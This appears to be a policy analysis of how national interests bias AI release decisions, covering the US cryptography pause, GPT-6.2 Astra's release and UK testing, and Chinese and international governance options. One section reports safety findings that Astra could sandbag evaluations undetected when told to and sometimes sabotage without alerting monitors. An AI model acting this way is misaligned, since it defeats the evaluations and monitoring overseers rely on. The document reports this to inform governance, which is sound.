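In the earlier example with a 2% threshold, approval brought the country gains worth 10, and a catastrophe meant a loss of 500. If exclusive use is worth 8 and carries no risk of its own, the threshold falls to 0.4%. If exclusive use is worth 9.5, the threshold falls to 0.1%, the same as the neutral threshold. If it is worth more than 10, the authority refuses even a perfectly safe model.

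National advantage can therefore push a regulator to approve a model's release when the country gains most from selling it around the world, as with an ordinary office assistant. It can also push the regulator to refuse when the country gains most from being the only one to have the model, which could be true of a tool that finds unknown flaws in foreign computers.

Such a refusal may not be safe either. Suppose internal use has a 0.3% risk of catastrophe. The country counts its own share of that risk as a loss of 1.5 and accepts it for an advantage of 8. The world's expected loss is 30, and a neutral decision-maker would see no benefit to offset it, except where the agencies used the model to prevent harm to everyone. People outside the government would see a cautious regulator refusing a release, while most of the danger came from the government's private use of the model.

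A refusal can also help a rival. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects American restrictions to push foreign users towards freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese. That would weaken the safety argument for refusal, because nobody can monitor or recall those models.

### The cryptography dispute

The government's quarrel with AI developers over cryptography concerns research rather than release. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that they had promptly told the government and that the public faced no immediate threat (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum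 standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

VandeHei reported that the developers had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work and finish it. According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic has been on hold since October and Google stopped in November. OpenAI paused too, though VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied.

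The NSA is now considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. Developers would also have to limit what their customers' models can do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

The NSA has an interest in seeing such results first, because it breaks codes and a weakness is most useful to it while nobody else knows about it. But on December 2 it publicly urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption, sooner than even the developers had expected. It would not have done so if it only wanted to exploit the weaknesses.

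A neutral decider would also want to keep the methods of attack from criminals while people replaced the old encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves restricted access to the findings, and they plan to move all their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. A neutral decider would be less likely to support the nationality rules, because the US government could classify some foreign cryptographers' work and bar them from reading their own research.

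Critics of the pause point to international competition. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and noted that, by some estimates, China is only 90 days behind. Altman, by contrast, thought the government was right to decide how such research should proceed.

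Whether a pause reduces exposure depends heavily on how soon a rival would make the same discovery. Suppose the Americans find a weakness in a form of encryption, a rival would find it three months later, and defenders need six months to replace the encryption once they are warned. Without a pause, the rival could exploit the weakness for three months, or for six if it stole the finding at once. A two-month pause that made theft impossible would also delay the warning by two months, so the rival could exploit the weakness for five months. The pause would therefore reduce the expected exposure only if the chance of theft without it was above two-thirds.

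If the rival were a year behind instead, defenders would have time to finish even after a pause. Theft would be the only danger, so the pause would help however small the chance of theft. The NSA's policy therefore makes more sense if the American lead is long, but people who argue for hurrying a release usually assume it is short.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra reached the public

OpenAI's Astra models are the best test of what an approval now requires, because the company gives them its highest rating for dangerous hacking ability. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that rating for the upcoming GPT-6 Astra and was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

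OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the rating. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. In one assessment, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a single file.

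OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later because it believed the safeguards were strong enough. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of ten unrelated tricks had an 8.5% chance of working on Astra, at least one would work about 59% of the time, compared with over 99% for the older model. OpenAI has other defences, including software that looks for abuse, and at first it limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

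OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a weakness that a cyber benchmark would not measure. Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so undetected, so a regulator cannot fully trust its evaluation results. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's monitors. OpenAI still considered Astra better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol because it broke safety restrictions less often when nobody told it to misbehave.

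OpenAI cited only its own rules when it explained the September release. On November 17, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next version. The report covers biological and chemical dangers, hacking, and the ability of AI to improve itself, so the company's review is broader than the NSA's threshold. However, OpenAI also sells the model it reviewed. Outsiders cannot tell what the government examined, because the government's benchmark is classified and its framework is secret.

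Two weeks later the British government's AI Security Institute published an outside test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose builders had reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

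Twelve successes do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still win all 12 about 5% of the time. The institute also noted that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given the models some extra access. It still thought the results supported the "Critical" rating.

The institute measured what the model can do if its safeguards fail or someone steals its weights, not the risk that an ordinary user would cause harm. The decision to release it therefore depended almost entirely on the safeguards, and the main public evidence about them is OpenAI's own judgment. Britain's cybersecurity agency responded to the tests by telling organisations to reassess their defences immediately. People in Britain had to prepare for a release that an American company had decided on, perhaps with its government's consent.

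In June the government acted against Fable 5 over one reported jailbreak. By the autumn OpenAI could sell a model that was better at hacking and still vulnerable to some jailbreaks. Officials may have learned to judge jailbreaks better, or OpenAI's voluntary delay may have satisfied them. They may also have treated OpenAI more leniently than a company they were fighting in court. A published decision would help distinguish between these explanations.

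### How much do the refusals prove?

The known delays have been short, at least where the government or a company held back a finished model. This table compares them with a 90-day lead.

| What was held back | Who decided | Delay | Share of a 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 18 days | 20% |
| GPT-5.6, for the general public | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | 14% |
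| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Up to 27 days after it announced the slowdown | 30% at most |
| Anthropic's cryptography research | Anthropic, at the NSA's request | Nearly 2 months so far | About two-thirds |

The percentages for the three models overstate the loss if work on the next model continued. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training for two weeks, but it chose to do so after the Hugging Face incident.

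A biased authority can still refuse some releases. With the earlier thresholds of 0.1% and 2%, a neutral decider and a national one would both refuse a model with a 5% risk. They would disagree only about models with risks between the two thresholds, and nobody can yet measure risks that precisely. A short delay is also a weak test of bias, since the government loses little of its lead and may gain time to protect its own computers.

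The reasons officials have given fit a decision-maker serving national interests more than a neutral one. In June they wanted to protect the American government's networks, and in the cryptography dispute they feared Chinese theft. They did not give harm to foreigners, or a model escaping human control, as the main reason in either case. If officials explained why they rejected the unnamed models that VandeHei mentions, their reasons could change this assessment.

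The absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence that the approvals were sound. If each of four releases had carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, twenty times the neutral threshold in the example, there would still have been a 92% chance of none occurring.

### What China reviews

China's system is older and better documented than the American one, but it was designed for a different danger. The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to generative AI services offered to the Chinese public. Providers of services that could sway or mobilise public opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch. Companies had filed 346 services by April 2025.

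The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had proposed tougher rules in April 2023. Its draft would have required an assessment of every generative AI product before the public could use it. The draft also covered research and development, which the final rules exempt if the developer does not serve the Chinese public. It required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version asks them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. Regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content.

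The final rules came out in July 2023, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and they direct officials to encourage innovation as well as protect security. Like Trump's 90-day review, the Chinese draft became milder before it took effect. Rivalry probably contributed, but the draft also required things no developer could do, such as guaranteeing that billions of pages of training data are true.

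The assessment mostly checks what a model will say. A technical standard that Chinese regulators adopted in 2024 lists 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial secrets. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate set on forbidden subjects.

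A model can therefore give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass the Chinese review. The government may be able to tolerate that error rate for embarrassing political remarks, but a single correct answer about making a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The Communist Party's own interest in staying in power makes Chinese regulators strict about speech, but it doesn't make them strict about the dangers that worry the rest of the world.

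The rules also apply to the service rather than the model, according to Hogue-Spears. A developer that only publishes a model's weights is not obviously providing a service to the public, and research and internal use need no assessment. These gaps matter more for catastrophic risk than for censorship, because foreigners and Chinese laboratories can run a model that no regulator has examined.

The wait for Chinese approval has become more predictable since ERNIE Bot's six-month delay. That delay ended on August 31, 2023, 16 days after China's measures took effect. Hogue-Spears, who studies Chinese AI, argues that published requirements help prepared companies move quickly because they know what evidence to bring. American developers have no public list of requirements.

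China has started to prepare for more dangerous models. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, non-binding guidance from September 2025, recognises loss of control as a risk and recommends circuit breakers under human authority. Instead of passing a separate AI law, the government added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, and the change took effect in January 2026. In July President Xi Jinping called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to extend the existing filing system to cover hacking ability and autonomy, which would need new technical standards but no new legal theory.

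Security pressure in China also pushes towards restriction. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. In July the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

Such limits would weaken the American argument for hurrying. If Beijing kept its best models at home, the chance that a rival releases a comparable model after an American refusal (q) would fall, at least for users outside China. So far, the talks have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing strong models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July and later those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

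## Could other countries or a treaty correct a national decision?

In the earlier example, 95% of the harm from a catastrophe falls outside the country whose authority approves the release. Foreign governments have no vote in that authority, but they could test the model themselves, penalize a careless approval, or demand a share in the decision.

The table below extends the example to the whole world. The release brings a total benefit of 10, and a catastrophe causes a total harm of 10,000. The national advantages add up to zero because any country's gain in relative power is an equal loss for other countries.

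| Who decides | Share of benefit | Share of loss | National advantage | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 50% | 5% | +5 | 2% |
| Ally | 15% | 10% | +1 | 0.25% |
| Rival | 5% | 20% | −5 | Refuses even a safe model |
| Everyone else | 30% | 65% | −1 | 0.03% |
| Neutral decider | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.1% |

None of these countries is neutral. The rival would block a harmless model to stop the home country from getting ahead, and the ally would accept two and a half times the risk that a neutral decision-maker would. Foreign influence can therefore make a decision less lax, but it can also make it too strict.

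### Testing by another country's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models before release since 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and count ten other countries with similar bodies.

A foreign test can change an authority's estimate of p, but not its threshold. Suppose American officials think a model carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, and their authority refuses licenses above a threshold of 2%. If British testers convince them that the risk is 3%, the authority will refuse. If the new estimate is only 1%, it will still approve, although a neutral decider would not. Foreign testers have less reason to hope that the model is safe, because their government gains little from its sales. They can also warn their own hospitals and banks about what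 it can do.

All of this requires access to the models, which Britain has no legal power to demand. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration dropped the request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

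A neutral decision-maker would have let both countries test at once, unless a second tester made theft much more likely. The same thing could happen again. As Conner noted, it is still unclear whether the secret American framework lets developers share models with foreign governments. The reversal suggests that the framework doesn't stop developers from sharing with Britain, but officials could change an unpublished rule without announcing it.

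The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons, lists the lack of a power of access among ten gaps in British AI policy. It adds that a company doesn't have to act when the institute's assessment is worse than the company's own. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Britain has only about 3% of the world economy, so a developer might leave.

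Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from sale in Europe. Because the European market is large, this power could deter a developer who needs customers there, but it would not protect Europeans from a disease that someone designed with the model elsewhere.

A tester that depends on goodwill may also hesitate to publish bad news. The British institute has shown no sign of doing so. Its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra were alarming, though they agreed with OpenAI's own rating of the danger.

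### When allies accept each other's approvals

Under mutual recognition, two regulators accept each other's decisions, so a developer has to apply only once. This saves time, which matters to a country with a lead of a few months.

The effect depends on what the regulators agree to recognise. If approval by either is enough, developers will apply to the laxer one, and the threshold in the table stays at 2%. This recreates the unilateralist's curse between countries. If both must approve, the threshold falls to the ally's 0.25%. An agreement that lets each regulator object within a few weeks would keep most of that protection without making the developer repeat every test.

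When regulators recognize each other's approvals, one regulator's mistake can spread to other countries, as it did in aviation. In March 2017 the American regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing had hurried to develop to compete with a new Airbus. The regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and regulators abroad relied heavily on its approval. A single faulty sensor could cause the aircraft's software to push the nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

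China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, Europe a day later, and the United States a day after that. European officials did their own review and kept the aircraft grounded ten weeks longer than the Americans did. They could do this even though they had earlier recognized the American certification. A similar power would work for an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights have been published, because nobody can recall the copies.

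No allied regulators recognise each other's decisions on frontier models yet. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, covers sharing information about risks and exploring coordinated evaluations. It could help the two countries develop common tests, but Britain has no licensing decisions for Canada to recognise.

Allies may have the same bias. In the table, the ally values the home country's lead at only 1. If it felt as threatened by the rival as the home country does and valued the lead at 5, its threshold would rise to 0.65%, more than six times the neutral one. Close allies also share intelligence, so they could all believe the same false report about a rival's progress.

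### Certifying the regulators

Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, and colleagues proposed a way to pressure lax regulators in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them, rather than companies or models. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

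If a country expects an approval to cost it its certificate, and the trade restrictions would cost it T, its threshold becomes

p < (bB + A − T)/(sL)

In the example, a T of 8 lowers the home country's threshold from 2% to 0.4%, and a T of 9.5 lowers it to the neutral 0.1%. The country gains only 5 from using and selling the model, so losing all of that would still leave a threshold of 1%. To lower it further, the restrictions would have to hurt other trade as well, or cut off the chips the country needs to keep its lead.

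Similar pressure has worked in aviation. In 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards, and for more than two years Mexican airlines could not add flights to American cities. Mexico changed its laws to regain its rating. But powerful countries can escape such pressure. The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering, and in 2016 its evaluators found that the United States did not comply with the standard on identifying companies' real owners. The task force never put the United States on its public list of countries with weak controls.

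In AI, the countries that would most need outside pressure are the United States and China, which have the leading developers and huge markets. Other countries have some leverage. Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print them. But Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to stop supplying it over a risky release.

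Ho and colleagues saw similar problems with an international standard-setter. Governments would need a reason to join, and standards might not keep up with the technology. As an incentive to join, they suggested offering members access to advanced AI. That could attract countries without their own developers, but the United States would gain little from it.

A certificate also covers a regulator's general practice rather than each decision, so a certified authority could still give in to pressure over one important model. National-security exemptions are another danger. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on AI risks, lets members leave out activities that protect their national security. Druzin and colleagues criticise the convention for not specifically addressing human extinction.

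### Putting the decision to a vote

Countries could instead decide together by majority vote, which would stop one very optimistic country from settling the matter alone. But Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent, a condition that is important in a race.

The next table applies this condition to five countries judging the harmful release from the earlier example. Biases are in standard deviations, and a positive bias is an overestimate.

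| Biases of the five countries | Chance of release if any one can approve | Chance if a majority must approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| All +0.5 | 84% | 17% |
| All +1 | 97% | 50% |
| Two +1, three unbiased | 85% | 14% |
| Two +1, two −1, one unbiased | 80% | 5% |

If five countries all share a bias of +1, a vote does no better than leaving the decision to one of them. A vote is more useful when it includes rivals, because a country that exaggerates the danger of an American release cancels out one that ignores it. A vote among close allies would be easier to arrange, but would correct less of the bias.

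Bostrom and colleagues left open who should vote. Limiting the vote to countries able to take the step would exclude those that had decided not to develop the technology because they thought it too dangerous, which would make approval more likely. Including everyone affected would correct this. In the earlier table of countries, a vote among the home country, its ally and its rival sets the threshold at 0.25%, because the ally's vote decides. If everyone else shares a fourth vote and three votes are needed, the threshold falls to 0.03%, which is stricter than a neutral decider would choose.

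Powerful countries would probably insist on a veto, which creates the opposite problem of blocking beneficial releases. If a release has a true value of +1 and five unbiased countries can each veto it, at least one will wrongly do so 58% of the time. A majority vote would wrongly refuse it only 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, as an example of such obstruction.

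Compensation might persuade some countries not to veto a release. If the release in the table of countries had a 0.05% risk, the home country would expect to gain 9.75 and the ally 2, while the rival and everyone else would lose 6.75 between them. The home country could pay them that much and still be 3 better off. At a 1% risk, the home country would gain only 5 and the others would lose 95, so it could not afford to compensate them. Bargaining could therefore allow the release at a 0.05% risk and stop it at 1%, but the countries would first have to agree on the risk and trust the home country to pay.

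### The failure of the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented the plan to a United Nations commission. The authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect all countries. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the control system was working.

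Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it was never adopted.

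Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. Most of the other voting countries were friendly to the United States, so the Soviet government had reason to doubt that a majority would be impartial. Stalin might have rejected any plan, since he had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb.

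An international AI authority could get stuck in the same way. The leading country would want inspections before it gave anything up, and the trailing country would suspect the rules were meant to keep it behind.

### Refusing as long as the rival refuses

Two rival states could restrain each other without giving any power to an international body. Under conditional refusal, each state refuses risky releases as long as it can verify that the other does the same.

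Suppose two states each have a model with a 1% risk of catastrophe. A state gains 5 from releasing its own model. If only one state releases, it gains another 5 from its lead, and the other state loses 5. Each release also does 5 in expected harm to each state. The first number in each cell is the home country's result and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival refuses | Rival approves |
|---|---|---|
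| Home country refuses | 0, 0 | −10, 5 |
| Home country approves | 5, −10 | −5, −5 |

Without an agreement, the home country does better by approving, whatever the rival does. Approving yields 5 rather than 0 if the rival refuses, and −5 rather than −10 if the rival approves. The rival faces the same choice, so both approve and lose 5, although each would have been better off if both had refused.

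Under conditional refusal, the rival refuses only as long as the home country does. If the rival is certain to follow an approval, the home country can no longer get 5 by approving alone. It gets 0 if both refuse and −5 if both approve, so it refuses. The threat to follow is believable because a state whose rival has already approved loses less by approving than by refusing.

But the rival may not notice in time. If v is the chance that it notices and responds soon enough to cancel the home country's lead, approving is worth 5(1 − v) − 5v, or 5 − 10v. Refusing is better only if v is above 50%. If officials valued the lead at 15 instead of 5, v would have to be above 75%, so verification has to be better when a government puts more value on being first.

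The agreement also works only if the two states are close in AI development. A rival three years behind could not answer an American release with one of its own, so the American government would lose nothing by breaking its promise. A three-month lead, which advocates of speed treat as a reason to approve, makes conditional refusal easier to sustain.

Other countries would get only part of the protection they need. With these payoffs, conditional refusal removes the motive to approve when the risk of each release is between 0.5% and 2%. Above 2%, both states would refuse anyway. Below 0.5%, both gain when both approve, so neither has a reason to refuse. At 0.3%, for example, each state gains 5 from its own release and loses 3 from the two risks together, yet each model carries three times the risk a neutral decider would accept.

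### What a rival could check

An agreement about public releases would be easier to verify than one about research, because other countries can easily see a release. The 1963 test ban likewise relied on events that each side could detect for itself. Release to a few selected customers is easier to hide, and internal use is easier still. A state could keep its promise not to release a model while its intelligence agencies used the model in secret.

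The two sides would also have to agree on which models were risky. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring between major rivals would be very difficult, though they noted that safety could be a shared interest.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at an American factory in Utah. For AI, inspectors might run agreed tests inside the developer's data centre and take away only the result. But they could still learn from the result how good a rival's model was at hacking, and they would need to know that the model they tested was the one in use.

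Punishing a treaty violation is harder than detecting one. If one state cheats, the other's main response is to release its own risky model, which adds to the danger for everyone else. A milder response, such as export restrictions or the release of a safer model, would do less harm but might not deter a government that expected to gain a decisive lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

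The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI safety, but they have not agreed to restrain releases. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the first step, taken at a summit in September 2026. The two sides could use a channel to warn each other about a model that had escaped control, and later to notify each other of releases they had refused.

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military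 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. The promise would not cover a civilian model that helped someone make a pathogen, even if both governments kept it.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described how the two leaders also differed in public on November 19. BigGo Finance noted that the United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Rivals have cooperated on nuclear testing, and they can cooperate on AI safety while competing over chips, but Chinese officials may suspect that American safety proposals have the same purpose as the export controls.

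Britain may try to bring in more countries. It will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute could act as a neutral mediator because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But China might not see it as neutral, since Britain is a close American ally.

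### Limits on capability

Some AI developers have proposed limits that would apply before anyone asks permission to release a model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

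OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI had not proposed a first limit, or explained who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

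Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it skills such as writing code. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the limit.

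Licensing only a model's release would let a security agency block the release and then use the model in secret. A limit on capability would prevent this, because no developer could build a model above a certain level. But governments would find the limit harder to accept, because their armed forces would have to give up the model too. OpenAI acknowledged that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A promise between companies would not stop a government from ordering one of them to exceed the limit, and officials would have a ready argument for giving that order if Chinese developers had not made the same promise.
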